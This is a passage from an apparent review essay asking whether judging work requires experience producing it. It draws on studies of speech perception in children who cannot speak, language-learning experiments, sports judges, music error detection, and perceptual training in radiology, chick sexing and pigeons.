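In 1962 Eric Lenneberg, who studied the biology of language, described a boy who had been unable from birth to coordinate the muscles of speech. Stromswold and Lichtenstein (2017) retell the case in *The Relationship between Phoneme Production and Perception in Speech-Impaired and Typically-Developing Children*. The boy cried normally as a baby but never babbled. Later he grunted as he gestured, and made noises like "Swiss yodeling" when he played. His IQ was somewhat low, between 70 and 85. Yet he had no difficulty understanding speech, either in ordinary life or in Lenneberg's tests.

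Context helps people follow a conversation even when they can't tell every sound apart. Stromswold and Lichtenstein therefore gave a harder test to another boy, aged three years and five months, who had normal hearing but spoke no intelligible words. They laid out 44 pictures of things with similar names, such as a wake, a lake and a rake, and asked him to point to each one as they named it. He got 42 right. For "hall" he chose a picture of a partly open door, and for "sore" he chose an eye with a tear. These look like mistakes about the pictures or the words' meanings, since neither wrong answer sounds like the right one.

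The test most similar to a reviewer's job was a 1990 experiment by Bishop, Brown and Robson, which Stromswold and Lichtenstein also describe. Children with cerebral palsy, whose speech was badly impaired or absent, saw a picture and heard its name, either said correctly or with one sound changed. They were as good at catching the changed words as children without a speech impairment. Their ability to detect errors in speech they could not produce themselves is hard to reconcile with the acquisition claim.

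Supporters of the motor theory could reply that these children have the commands for speech in some abstract form, even though their muscles can't carry them out. This might save the theory, but it would not support the acquisition claim, because the children would have a speaker's knowledge without ever having spoken.

Other studies of speech disorders are less clear. Children who say "wabbit" for "rabbit" tend to distinguish "r" from "w" less sharply when they listen, and some children with severe speech disorders struggle to recognise rhymes. But difficulty hearing speech sounds can cause poor speech, as it does in most children with substantial hearing loss, so the correlation doesn't show that speaking improves listening. A few children who hear well but cannot speak provide stronger evidence on whether speaking is necessary for understanding speech.

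Stromswold and Lichtenstein also tested 28 children aged three to five whose speech was developing normally. The children chose the right picture out of four for 63% of words and pronounced the relevant sound correctly in 85%. After the researchers adjusted for age, a child's accuracy in speaking did not predict accuracy in listening, although with only 28 children they could have missed a moderate link. In 87 of 1,260 cases, a child both misheard and mispronounced the same word, compared with about 70 expected if the two kinds of error were unrelated. The child made the same mistake both times in only nine of the 87, such as hearing "robe" as "rope" and also saying "rope".

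### Adults who lost their speech

The neuroscientist Gregory Hickok and his colleagues have studied adults who learned to speak normally and then lost the ability. Stromswold and Lichtenstein cite two of these studies, one of people with temporary speech impairment and one of people with permanent damage. In both, the adults could still perceive speech normally.

*Effect of Bilateral Opercular Syndrome on Speech Perception* reports on two patients who lost their speech after damage to both sides of the brain. Both did well at matching words to pictures and telling similar words apart. But the patient with more extensive damage to the motor areas could not reliably tell made-up words apart and scored at the bottom of the scale on a test of speech in noise. The other patient, whose right motor area was largely intact, did well on both. Perhaps motor knowledge helps when the listener has no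 familiar word to rely on or can't hear clearly. However, the intact area was not enough to let the second patient speak, and two patients are too few to settle what it contributed to listening.

Other evidence supports this weaker version of the theory. People with Broca's aphasia, a disorder in which brain damage severely impairs speech, can have trouble understanding others in adverse conditions, according to *Audiovisual integration of speech in a patient with Broca's Aphasia*. Researchers have also used magnetic pulses to disturb the motor areas of healthy people. *Dissociating Contributions of the Motor Cortex to Speech Perception and Response Bias* reports that this consistently changes performance on demanding speech tasks. It also notes that critics suspect the pulses affect which answer people choose, not what they hear. In signal detection terms, a shift in criterion could be mistaken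 for a loss of sensitivity.

According to *Embodied Speech*, Hickok and his colleagues think that motor knowledge plays a part when listeners have to attend to individual syllables or sounds, but adds little to ordinary listening. Checking someone's pronunciation requires attending to individual sounds, so the advantage claim could be true of checking even if it is false of conversation. The children with cerebral palsy show that people who cannot speak can still do such checking, at least in a quiet room and with familiar words.

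These adults are strong evidence against the maintenance claim when the skill is telling everyday words apart. It is less clear how far the result extends to other work. A native speaker has heard the language since birth and still hears it every day, whereas few reviewers have had as much practice at anything they review.

### Practising in one direction

Experimenters can decide how adults practise a new language, though they can't randomly assign children to grow up without speaking. In *Beyond Explicit Rule Learning*, DeKeyser (1997) taught 61 people an invented language with 32 words and four grammar rules. One rule was that a verb ended in "-ra" if the action involved a tool and "-so" if it didn't. The learners studied the rules until they made almost no mistakes on written tests about them, then practised using them for eight weeks.

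For some learners, practice on a given rule always meant reading a sentence and choosing the matching picture out of four. For others it meant looking at a picture and typing the sentence. Each of these learners practised two of the rules in one way and two in the other, so everyone had the same total practice at understanding and producing. A third group practised every rule both ways, with half as many items each way. At the end, DeKeyser tested all the rules in both directions:

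| Final test | Rule practised in the tested direction | Rule practised only in the other direction | Rule practised both ways, half as much each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding: errors out of 16 | 0.63 | 1.42 | 0.75 |
| Understanding: seconds per answer | 3.6 | 5.8 | 3.4 |
| Producing: errors out of 16 | 1.00 | 2.68 | 0.60 |
| Producing: seconds per answer | 5.0 | 8.3 | 5.2 |

People who had only ever produced sentences with a rule were slower to understand sentences that used it, and made about twice as many errors. This resembles the use specificity found in programming. Their errors were still few, at about 9%, and when the learners had to do mental arithmetic at the same time, the difference in comprehension errors disappeared but the difference in speed remained. We can't tell from the experiment how much practice at producing sentences had helped, because no group learned the rules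 but didn't practise.

DeKeyser expected the people who split their practice to come out in between, but they did about as well as those who had practised in one direction only (last column). If reviewing works like this, a programmer could give up some reviewing time to write code without becoming noticeably worse at reviewing. But the group had only 20 people, so a small loss could have gone undetected.

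### Speaking as practice for listening

Hopman and MacDonald (2018), in *Production Practice During Language Learning Improves Comprehension*, found a much larger benefit from producing language. They taught people an invented language for describing aliens that moved in various landscapes, and randomly assigned them to practise either speaking or understanding it. The speakers saw a picture and described it aloud. The listeners saw a picture, heard a phrase, and decided whether the two matched. Both groups heard the correct description after every attempt, and on some other trials they only watched and listened.

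The later tests measured only understanding. In one, people heard a description and chose between two pictures. In another, they heard sentences and had to identify the ungrammatical ones. The analysis covered 52 people from each group. The speakers were more accurate and faster, although *How talking more can make you better at listening* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2018) notes that they had never done a comprehension exercise.

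This is good evidence for the advantage claim. The listeners had practised something close to reviewing, with feedback each time, and people who had practised producing the language were still better at catching errors. But the listeners learned the language too, so the result doesn't support the acquisition claim. Both groups were beginners, so the experiment can't show whether an expert who already knows the grammar would gain anything by speaking.

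### When speaking gets in the way

Practice at producing the sounds of a new language can impair learning to hear them. Baese-Berk and Samuel (2016), in *Listeners beware*, trained Spanish speakers to hear the difference between "s" and "sh", which Spanish does not use. On each trial, a learner heard two different syllables and then one of them again, and had to identify which it was. Half of the learners also had to repeat the last syllable aloud before answering. Everyone completed 440 trials with feedback over two days. The 15 people who only listened learned to hear the boundary between the sounds, while the 15 who also spoke still did no better than guessing.

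*Interactions between speech perception and production during learning of novel phonemic categories* (Baese-Berk, 2019) reports a similar result for English speakers learning two versions of "d" that count as the same sound in English. After two days, 11 of the 18 people who repeated the sounds aloud were still at chance in telling them apart. Several of the 11 nevertheless pronounced the two sounds differently, so they had begun to produce a distinction that they couldn't judge by ear. In a second experiment, new learners trained for three days. Some who repeated the sounds aloud and had learned nothing after two days improved on the third, so speaking may partly delay learning.

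A later experiment suggests that much of the harm comes from having to speak too soon. In *Just give it time*, Baese-Berk and Samuel (2022) repeated the "s" and "sh" training but made learners wait before speaking. The harm shrank with a wait of about two seconds and vanished with about four. They suggest that learners need a moment to take in a sound before switching to another task. In the 2016 experiment, naming an unrelated letter aloud had also interfered with learning, though less than repeating the syllable did. The comparison between waiting and not waiting is imperfect because the learners who didn't wait came from the earlier experiment.

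### Why the results differ

Part of the answer may be what people were learning. As Baese-Berk and Samuel point out, a rule of grammar is the same in speaking and listening. But for a sound like the English "r", a speaker has to learn where to put the tongue, while a listener has to learn what to listen for.

The speaking tasks also differed. Hopman and MacDonald's speakers had to recall every word and ending, while listeners could sometimes reject a phrase because of one wrong word. Recalling something tends to strengthen memory more than recognising it does. Baese-Berk's learners didn't have to recall anything, because they only repeated a sound they had just heard. They also had to speak between hearing the sound and judging it.

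This doesn't explain why DeKeyser's learners understood a rule less well after producing than after practice at understanding. The difference may be that they already knew the rules and spent eight weeks getting faster at using them, while Hopman and MacDonald's learners were still finding out what the rules were. Producing may be a good way to learn rules for both speaking and understanding, but a poorer way to get faster at understanding once the rules are known. An experimenter could test this by repeating Hopman and MacDonald's study with learners who had already been taught the grammar, and seeing whether speaking still helped more than listening.

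The results for sounds aren't consistent either. In the small study *Improvement of speech perception following articulatory-target based production training*, learners practised the tongue position for an American English vowel, and most also got better at hearing it. One learner's pronunciation moved further from the American vowel, and his hearing of it got worse too. But Baese-Berk describes an earlier experiment by Hattori in which Japanese speakers learned to pronounce "r" and "l" better but didn't get better at telling them apart.

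### Checking translations

People who *revise* translations judge another person's work against the original, and people who *post-edit* judge and correct a machine's draft. Suppose the French original says "Il viendra éventuellement" and the draft says "He will eventually come". The French means that he may come, but the English is fluent, so an editor who reads only the English has no reason to object. Someone who knows both languages can catch the mistake without ever having translated anything, since reading French is enough to learn what "éventuellement" means.

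Experience in translating could still help a reviser. Someone who once made this mistake and heard about it from a client may distrust the word from then on. Experience is also likely to matter more for repairing errors than for spotting them, because the reviser has to write a better sentence. But a good translator may be tempted to rewrite sentences that have nothing wrong with them, which counts as a false alarm in revision.

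To test whether good translators make good revisers, a researcher would have to ask the same people to translate one text and revise another containing known errors, and mark them down for needless changes. Post-editing machine translation would need a separate test, because a machine may make different mistakes from a person, and translators who have learned to watch for their own mistakes could be looking for the wrong ones.

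## Physical experience and the accuracy of judges and observers

A gymnastics judge usually sees a vault once, at full speed, and has to score it. Some psychologists propose that an observer perceives a movement using the motor system that would perform it. This *motor simulation* hypothesis extends the motor theory of speech perception to the whole body, and it would give judges who can vault an advantage.

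*Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2023) describes the hypothesis that seeing a movement activates the commands that would make the observer's own muscles produce it, although the observer stays still. On this hypothesis, the observer then recognises the action from knowing what those commands do. The best-known version of the hypothesis followed the discovery of mirror neurons in macaque monkeys. *Embodied Cognition With and Without Mental Representations* (Raab and Araújo, 2019) explains that these cells are active both during a movement and while watching one.

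On this view, a judge who has never done a handspring has no commands for one, and should miss faults that a gymnast would catch. The prediction is less clear for judges who no longer do gymnastics. A former gymnast of fifty may be too stiff to vault but still have the commands, and if so she should judge as well as ever. If the commands fade, or change as her body changes, her judging should get worse.

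### Gymnastics judges

Studies of gymnastics judges disagree. In a video test, 58 judges rated 31 gymnasts performing a skill on the balance beam, and those who could do the skill themselves judged it more accurately. They were better at detecting errors in the angles of the gymnasts' joints, according to *Action Quality Assessment Model Using Specialists' Gaze Location and Kinematics Data* (Hirosawa, Kato and colleagues, 2023). The paper also cites a study of trampoline judging in which experience as an athlete mattered more than experience of judging or watching.

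*Gaze behavior of gymnastics judges* (2018) reports a different result for the vault. Thirty-five judges rated 21 gymnasts. Judges with a higher licence were more accurate, but those who could do the vault themselves were no more accurate than those who couldn't. Being able to do the vault did affect where judges looked, giving them gaze patterns similar to those of the highly licensed judges, except that they looked more at the gymnasts' feet. With only 35 judges, the study could have missed a modest advantage in accuracy, so it contradicts the beam result less strongly than it seems to.

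Heinen, Vinken and Velentzas (2012), in *Judging Performance in Gymnastics*, compared 23 licensed judges who had never been able to do a handspring on the vault with 23 sports students who could do one but had never judged. Everyone scored 20 vaults on a scale from zero to eight. The students' scores were about a point lower, but the two groups ranked the vaults in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.87. Heinen and colleagues conclude that doing the vault prepares people to judge it as well as watching it does.

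Supporting that conclusion would require a third group of people who had neither done the vault nor judged it. All the participants saw three sample vaults with their typical scores, and anyone might get the order roughly right after that. The correlation also measures agreement between the groups, and both could have missed the same faults. Still, the result shows that people who can't do a vault can reach much the same ranking as people who can, although the judges had done some basic gymnastics.

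Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Professional Experience Moderates Behavioral Performance and Sensorimotor-Related Cortical Activity During Scoring Decision-Making*, measured blood oxygen in the brains of 49 aerobic gymnastics judges as they watched three-second clips. The 23 experts had officiated for an average of 14.5 years, and the other 26 judges for two. The experts were more accurate than the less experienced judges, by about 8 percentage points when scoring how well a gymnast performed a move and 10 points when scoring its difficulty. In two brain areas linked to movement and bodily sensation, the experts had more activity when scoring performance, while the less experienced judges had more when scoring difficulty.

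This is compatible with motor simulation but weak evidence for it. Yin and colleagues grouped the judges by officiating experience, not by whether they could do the moves, and the experts were 14 years older on average. Three other international judges had set the correct scores, so the experts may have done better partly because they shared those judges' conventions.

Experience of judging also mattered in a rugby study that Ziv, Lidor and colleagues (2020) describe in *Gaze Behavior of Referees in Sport*. Nine elite referees, nine trainee referees and nine experienced players who had never refereed watched videos of scrums and decided whether to penalise anyone. Both groups of referees were more accurate than the players. Playing was evidently not enough to make someone a good referee, though it may have helped any referees who had played.

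None of these studies assigned physical experience at random. Judges who can do a difficult beam skill probably started gymnastics young and spent years hearing coaches correct them and their teammates. That alone could have made them better judges.

### Predicting free throws

Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues (2008), in *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players*, tried to separate the effect of playing from the effect of watching. They compared ten professional basketball players, ten "expert watchers" (five coaches and five sports journalists) and ten students who had never played. The expert watchers spent about as many hours a week watching basketball as the players spent training. Everyone watched videos of free throws that stopped at one of ten points, some before the ball left the shooter's hand, and then answered "in", "out" or "I don't know".

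| Group | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Correct when they gave a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 66.7% | 3.8% | 29.5% | 95% |
| Coaches and journalists | 43.8% | 16.9% | 39.3% | 72% |
| Students | 40.4% | 10.2% | 49.4% | 80% |

Overall, the coaches and journalists were no more accurate than the students. They were wrong more often when they made a prediction, probably because the students tended to wait until they could see the ball's flight before answering. The players did better even when the clip ended before the ball had left the shooter's hand, so they must have been judging from the shooter's body.

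In a second experiment, Aglioti and colleagues stimulated the observers' motor cortex with magnetic pulses and measured how strongly muscles in the hand and forearm responded. When the clip ended just as the ball left the shooter's hand, the players' hand muscle responded more to shots that would miss than to shots that would go in. The other two groups' responses did not differ between misses and successful shots. At that moment, the angle of the shooter's little finger was the only measured joint angle that distinguished the two kinds of shot.

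These results fit motor simulation closely, but later research makes the behavioural advantage less certain. In Li and Feng's (2020) *The effects of sport expertise and shot results on basketball players' action*, which tested 88 men, college and recreational players predicted free throws better than non-athletes only once the ball was falling, when they no longer needed to read the shooter's body. *The Effect of Judgement Bias on Cue Utilization for Shot Prediction* cites studies in which experts did better only on shots that went in. Players would show this pattern if they simply expected more shots to go in (a difference in criterion), even if they were no better at telling hits from misses (sensitivity). This bias can't fully explain Aglioti and colleagues' result, because half the shots in their study missed and the players still made very few wrong predictions.

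The players in that experiment may also have become professionals partly because they were good at reading other people's movements. And the participants only had to predict shots, whereas a coach can see where the ball lands and then work out what was wrong with the throw.

### Learning to move and learning to see

Training experiments avoid the problem that skilled players may have been different from the start. Casile and Giese (2006), in *Nonvisual motor training influences biological motion perception*, blindfolded people and taught them an awkward way of moving their arms as they walked, using only touch and spoken feedback. Before and after the training, they watched point-light videos, in which a moving person appears only as dots at the main joints. They became better at recognising the movement they had learned, although they had never seen themselves do it. The people who performed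 the movement most accurately also recognised it best.

Since the improvement was specific to the learned movement, familiarity with the test can't easily explain it. This is strong evidence for the advantage claim that making a movement can improve a person's ability to see it. But the learners might have improved as much by watching for the same amount of time.

Urgesi, Fabbro and colleagues (2012), in *Long- and short-term plastic modeling of action prediction abilities in volleyball*, assigned some adolescents to physical practice and others to practice by watching, and tested how well they could predict the outcome of serves. Those who practised physically got better at reading the server's body, while those who watched improved only at reading the path of the ball. Similarly, among adults, supporters who watched volleyball could predict serves better than novices from the start of the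 ball's flight, but only players could predict them better than novices from the server's body.

Urgesi and colleagues conclude that people need direct experience of a movement to predict its outcome in this way. If they are right, the acquisition claim is true of one component of judging. But the adolescents who only watched may have needed more time, or to be told which part of the server's body to look at. Also, an official who sees where the ball lands doesn't need to predict this from the server's shoulder.

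### Finding wrong notes

Music students spend much of their ear training on *sight-singing*, or singing from notation they haven't rehearsed. Davis's *Error Detection in the Aural Skills Class* describes a survey answered by 336 American music schools. Sight-singing took up the largest share of first-year classes, while 84% of the instructors said they gave the least time to detecting errors. This would make sense if learning to sing the right notes also taught students to hear wrong ones.

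The evidence that musical training improves error detection is mixed. Davis lists Deborah Sheldon's 1998 study among those suggesting that sight-singing and ear training help. Because Sheldon's training included both, the benefit can't be credited to singing alone. Other studies that Davis cites found no relationship between error detection and sight-singing ability, years of lessons or ensemble experience. Davis concludes that detecting errors is a distinct skill that students have to practise separately.

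*The effect of memory and presentation mode in melodic error detection* also found no significant link between college musicians' ability to find errors in a melody and their years of private piano lessons, though those with a better memory for notes tended to find more errors. Nichols and Stambaugh (2021) cite research showing that perceiving a beat and producing one are closely related but not interchangeable. They suggest that tapping or singing a beat gives a musician feedback that listening doesn't. Performing could therefore be useful practice for a listener, but the correlations in Davis's review show that it doesn't reliably make performers good at finding errors.

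### People who have never made the movement

Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, tested people born with missing or severely shortened arms. Across eight experiments, and despite some individual variation, these participants perceived, predicted, understood and remembered arm movements as efficiently as other people. They would be expected to have trouble if perceiving movements required motor simulation. They even saw a moving arm as slightly ahead of its real position, an error that other researchers had taken as a sign of motor simulation.

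Vannuscorps and Caramazza later qualified this conclusion. In their 2023 study, eight people born without typical arms watched an actress mime actions such as playing the guitar, in clips that grew longer until they could name the action. They needed no more of the clip than 27 people with typical arms. But when they saw a different set of arm actions in point-light videos, which show movement only as dots, they recognised fewer than the controls did. The seven who had legs typically named 10 of the 20 arm actions, compared with 14 for the controls, though they did as well as the controls on actions that depended on the legs. In ordinary video, all eight recognised nearly all the arm actions they had struggled with as dots.

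Motor simulation therefore seems to be a useful backup when the view is poor, as motor knowledge may be when speech is hard to hear. One of the eight participants had working hands attached close to the shoulders, and so had some relevant experience. Naming an action is also much easier than grading it. Someone can recognise that an actress is pretending to play the guitar without noticing that her fingers are in the wrong place.

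### People who have stopped

The coaches in Aglioti and colleagues' experiment had stopped playing about nine years earlier, on average, and still watched basketball every week. Their group's poor results give the maintenance claim weak support, because there were only five coaches and Aglioti and colleagues combined their results with the journalists'. The coaches may also never have been as good at predicting shots as the professionals were, in which case they had less skill to lose.

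Better evidence comes from people whose ability to move declined while researchers were testing them. Vannuscorps and Caramazza describe a patient, J.R., whose brain disease damaged the areas that control movement. Over three years, J.R. found it increasingly hard to perform actions but still recognised them as quickly and accurately as healthy people did. *Embodying functionally relevant action sounds in patients with spinal cord injury* reports that people with paralysed legs recognised the sounds of leg actions as well as able-bodied people did. It also cites earlier research in which people with spinal injuries were less sensitive to movement in point-light videos. Losing the ability to make a movement may therefore matter mainly when the observer has little to see.

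These cases count against the strong claim that people must keep practising familiar actions to recognise them, but they don't show whether a retired gymnast gets worse at finding subtle faults. To test that, researchers would have to follow gymnasts who become judges, some of whom keep training while others stop, and test every year how well they spot known faults in vaults.

This research supports the advantage claim more than the other two, especially for judging a body in motion before the result is visible. Even that advantage may not extend to written work, because an editor or code reviewer sees the finished text and not the movements that produced it. It may not extend to radiology either, because a scan shows no movement that the radiologist could have practised.

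## Visual diagnosis: expert judges who make nothing

Radiologists look for tumours, fractures and other abnormalities in X-rays and other scans, but they don't usually make the images themselves. Radiographers take the X-rays. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (Waite, Grigorian and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment that compared the two professions. The radiographers had spent more than ten years checking the technical quality of X-rays, and their eye movements over a chest X-ray resembled those of senior radiologists. Yet they diagnosed less accurately than trainee radiologists with under six years' experience. The trainees also had medical degrees, but a decade of making X-rays had evidently not made up the difference.

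A radiologist reads an X-ray and decides whether a hip is broken, much as a code reviewer reads a program and decides whether it is faulty. This similarity makes the radiologist the reviewer's counterpart, even though one could call the diagnosis the radiologist's product and compare the reviewer to the colleague who checks the report. Radiologists learn to judge hips without making them, so they are a clear counterexample to the premise that people get the knowledge for judging only by producing, provided that they are good judges. Waite and colleagues put their error rate at about a third for scans that contain an abnormality, and say it has not improved in seventy years, but radiologists still do much better than untrained people.

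### How people learn to see a fault

*Perceptual learning* is an improvement, through practice, in the ability to pick up information with the senses. Part of it is discovering which features matter. A novice looking for small lumps in the lungs spends time on the heart, which is conspicuous but irrelevant, while an experienced radiologist looks at the lungs. People also learn to take in the relevant features faster and with less effort.

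Learning to diagnose by eye takes many cases and, usually, someone to give the correct diagnosis for each one. One theory is that the later stages of the visual system learn which signals from the earlier stages help to separate the categories, and give those signals more weight. The learner doesn't have to be able to put the difference into words, just as most people can tell a man's face from a woman's without being able to list the cues they use.

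After reading enough cases, radiologists also seem to recognise that a whole image looks wrong before they find the fault. In one study that Waite and colleagues describe, readers' eyes landed on 67% of the cancers in a set of mammograms (breast X-rays) within the first second. In another, turning mammograms upside down made experienced radiologists less accurate but didn't affect trainees, presumably because the experienced radiologists relied more on knowing how a normal breast looks as a whole. Researchers disagree about how much the first glimpse helps. In an experiment with chest X-rays, radiologists did just as well without it.

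### What short training achieves

A perceptual learning module is a computer exercise that presents many cases in a short time and corrects each answer. Salava and Salmela (2022), in *Perceptual learning modules in undergraduate dermatology teaching*, gave such modules to 39 Finnish medical students. Each trial had three screens. On the first, the student saw four photographs of skin diseases and picked the one that showed, for example, rosacea. On the second, the student saw that choice again and reported which features had decided it, such as the shape or location of the marks, and how confident they were. The third showed the correct photograph beside the chosen one, with a running score. The next trial covered another of the 47 diagnoses. Each repetition of the module used new photographs.

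The students' accuracy rose from 66% to 94%, and their average time per answer fell from ten seconds to six. They were also taking a dermatology course at the time, and the study had no control group, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the modules. Only 18 of the 39 students completed all six tests.

Chen, HolcDorf and colleagues (2017), in *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs*, ran a cleaner test with 142 people with no experience reading X-rays. They used X-rays of patients whose fractures surgeons had confirmed, and cropped each one into separate images of the broken hip and the other hip. On each trial, a learner saw one hip and pressed a key to say whether it had a fracture. After a mistake, the learner saw the image again with arrows pointing to any fracture. Nobody taught the learners any rules. In the two experiments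 that tested learners before training, they started at 56% correct, barely better than guessing.

The learners trained on between 200 and 1,280 images, depending on the experiment. On average they never matched the five radiologists and five trainee radiologists who took a similar test, but they came close. *Evaluating the effectiveness of different perceptual training methods* (Marris, Perfors and colleagues, 2023) reports averages after the longest training of about 90% for the learners and 94% for the experts. The five best learners in that experiment did overtake the radiologists. Chen and colleagues chose these five on the first half of the final test and scored them on the second half, so the result isn't just a matter of picking the luckiest. They estimate that learners this good need about 1,121 images, or 52 minutes, to match the radiologists. These findings apply only to roughly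 the best fifth of learners, and only to one bone.

Chen and colleagues found that people who saw only difficult images did worse afterwards than those who saw a random selection, despite having more practice. The researchers had expected people to learn faster from difficult images. Showing the same images twice worked as well as showing twice as many different ones.

Lung tumours are harder to see than broken hips. Sha, Toh and colleagues (2020), in *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs*, gave 60 novices 180 training trials a day for four days. Learners saw two chest X-rays side by side, clicked on the one they thought contained a tumour, and found out whether they were right. They then clicked where they thought the tumour was, and an outline showed its true position. In separate tests without feedback, they saw one image at a time and said whether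 it came from a patient with cancer.

Before training, participants were guessing, with a sensitivity (d′) of about zero. In the largest experiment, 24 people took a final test, and their d′ on images they had never seen before rose from 0.08 to 0.74. They had therefore learned something about tumours in general, not just which pictures to flag. Further tests suggested that they were picking up the contrast between a tumour and the surrounding tissue, because they did well when shown a patch that included some of that tissue but poorly when shown little more than the tumour.

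A d′ of 0.74 is still modest, and the 60 learners showed no sign of having learned to see the faintest tumours. After training, they flagged 66% of new images with the most obvious tumours but only 41% of those with the faintest, the same rate as for healthy images. This seriously limits the method's usefulness for training reviewers to catch subtle faults.

DiGirolamo, DiDominica and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple expressions of "expert" abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning*, asked whether an expert's first impression takes years to develop. Twenty undergraduates learned to sort microscope images of skin into normal tissue and four kinds of disease. The computer corrected each answer, highlighted any diseased area, and dropped a category once the student had identified it quickly and correctly three times in a row. Training took 45 minutes on average. The students then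 saw 288 images for half a second each, each followed by a scrambled image to stop further processing.

The students' d′ for telling diseased tissue from normal was 1.06, about what someone would score by flagging 70% of the diseased images and 30% of the normal ones. It was almost the same for images they had not seen before. They did better than chance even when they said they were guessing. When they said they knew, the best performers were those who had learned to recognise normal tissue fastest, while how many diseased images they had needed to see made no difference. Learning what sound work looks like may therefore help people to detect faults. But they were much worse at diagnosis. When the students correctly flagged an image as diseased, they named the right disease 35% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

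### Chicks and pigeons

Egg producers want to separate male chicks from females soon after they hatch. Professional sexers do this by looking at a bump the size of a pinhead inside the chick's vent, and can sort 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy. Yet they say that in many cases they have no idea how they decide (Horsey, 2002, *The art of chicken sexing*).

Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, asked a man who had sexed 55 million chicks to circle the important part of each of 18 pictures. Comparing the circled areas, they found a bump that was rounded in males and pointed or flat in females. They put this on a one-page instruction sheet that took about a minute to read. Novices who read it improved from 60.5% to 84% correct on the pictures, while those who took the test twice without it did slightly worse the second time. The instructed novices also tended to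 get the same pictures wrong as five professionals did.

The professionals scored only 72%, but the comparison is unfair to them because the pictures came from articles illustrating rare and difficult types, and a sexer can press on a live chick to see the bump change shape. The sheet also didn't teach anyone to handle a chick. The professionals estimated that they had needed about two and a half months to reach 95% accuracy, and some had needed years to learn the rarest types. During that time experts checked their work, and when sexers disagreed about a chick, they could cut it open to determine its sex. Like Kruger and Dunning's ten-minute logic packet, the sheet shows that a simple rule can replace some of this practice.

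Pigeons can learn to classify medical images, though they can't read rules and have never prepared a microscope slide. In *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers*, Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) showed four pigeons images of breast tissue and gave them food for pecking the correct button, benign or malignant. The birds' accuracy rose from 50% to 85% in 15 days, and was almost as high on new images as on familiar ones. A second group learned to detect specks of calcium in mammograms, with 72% accuracy on new images and 84% on familiar ones.

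A third group had to tell malignant lumps from benign ones in mammograms, which radiologists also find difficult. After 80 days, two of the four birds were right about 80% of the time on the training images, but all four were guessing on new images because they had memorised the old ones. Each bird had only 20 lumps to learn from, so a larger set might have worked better. The same thing could happen to people who train on a small collection of faulty programs, so a firm should test them on faults they haven't seen.

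### Whether reading more scans keeps the skill up

Radiologists spend their whole careers judging images without producing them. If people who judge without producing lose their skill, long-serving radiologists should be worse than those in mid-career. *A machine learning model based on readers' characteristics to predict their performances* (Gandomkar, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) tested 905 doctors who read mammograms, using sets of 60 cases, 20 of them cancers. Each doctor's score was the probability that they would rate a random cancer case as more suspicious than a random normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Doctors with at least 18 years' experience averaged 0.85, those with 10 to 18 years 0.86, and those with less than three years 0.79. Poor readers may have left the job, which would hide some decline. Even so, these results are evidence that reviewing alone can keep up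 the knowledge needed for judging.

It is less clear how much a radiologist has to read. Gandomkar and colleagues list minimums of 960 mammograms over two years in the United States, 2,000 a year in Australia and 5,000 a year in Europe. They cite studies in which people who read more were better at catching cancers, and others in which volume made no difference. Some studies even found that people who read more were worse at clearing healthy women.

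In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, Molins, Macià and colleagues (2008) had 28 Spanish radiologists read the same 200 mammograms. The 21 who read mammograms routinely caught 85% of the cancers and correctly cleared 66% of the healthy women. The other seven caught 84% and cleared 56%. (Medical papers call these rates "sensitivity" and "specificity", but sensitivity here means the hit rate, not d′.) These figures imply a d′ of about 1.45 for the routine readers and 1.15 for the others. Among the routine readers, however, those who read more than 5,000 mammograms a year were not significantly more accurate than those who read fewer.

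Gandomkar and colleagues' data suggest why the two comparisons came out differently:

| Mammogram cases read per week | Readers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.70 |
| Fewer than 20 | 261 | 0.78 |
| 20–50 | 72 | 0.84 |
| 51–100 | 113 | 0.85 |
| 101–150 | 122 | 0.86 |
| 151–200 | 167 | 0.85 |
| More than 200 | 157 | 0.87 |

Most of the difference in scores is between people who read fewer than 20 cases a week and people who read 20 to 50. Every routine reader in the Spanish study read at least 1,890 mammograms a year, or about 36 a week, so they were all in the range where extra volume goes with little improvement. The American minimum is about nine a week, which is below that range. But people who read few mammograms may also differ in other ways, such as having less training, and these averages don't adjust for that. Gandomkar and colleagues did adjust for such differences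 and still found that higher volume went with better scores.

A small study, *Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* (Lewis, Wells and colleagues, July 2026), found no such benefit. It tested 35 readers on 30 cases, ten of them cancers. Those who read 101 to 200 cases a week cleared 58.8% of the healthy women, while those who read 20 or fewer cleared 74.6%. The busier readers also caught more of the cancers, 68.8% against 59.2%, though this difference could easily be chance. They seem to have had a lower threshold for calling something suspicious, and there is no sign that they were better at telling cancer from harmless specks.

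Molins and colleagues also asked whether the routine readers followed up the women they had sent for further tests. Those who did had 37% higher odds of correctly clearing a healthy woman, but were no better at catching cancers. This makes sense, because following up these women shows a radiologist which alarms were false but doesn't reveal the cancers the radiologist missed. The evidence is thin, since only three of the 21 readers did not follow up, and they may have differed in other ways. Separate evidence is needed to show when feedback improves judgement in general.

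### Which written work resembles a scan

The training worked best when learners had only two answers to choose from. Marris and colleagues gave 90 novices the harder task of grading liver fat on a seven-point scale from ultrasound images. No objective measure was available, so they used the average grade given by five experts as the correct answer. After 400 trials with feedback, the novices' average error had fallen by about 0.7 of a grade, but it was still nearly half a grade larger than the experts'. Most of the learning happened in the first of four sessions, so more of the same practice might not have closed the gap.

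Radiologists also have to know what an abnormality means once they have spotted it. Chen and colleagues point out that their training module left out this part of diagnosis, which requires an understanding of how disease develops. Radiologists learn that in medical school, not by making anything, so they remain a counterexample, but a module alone would not be enough to train one. Waite and colleagues cite two studies in which radiologists' skill at screening mammograms was only moderately related to their skill at interpreting the abnormalities that screening finds. A radiologist who finds a broken hip also leaves the repair to a surgeon, whereas authors and programmers often expect a reviewer to say how to fix the work.

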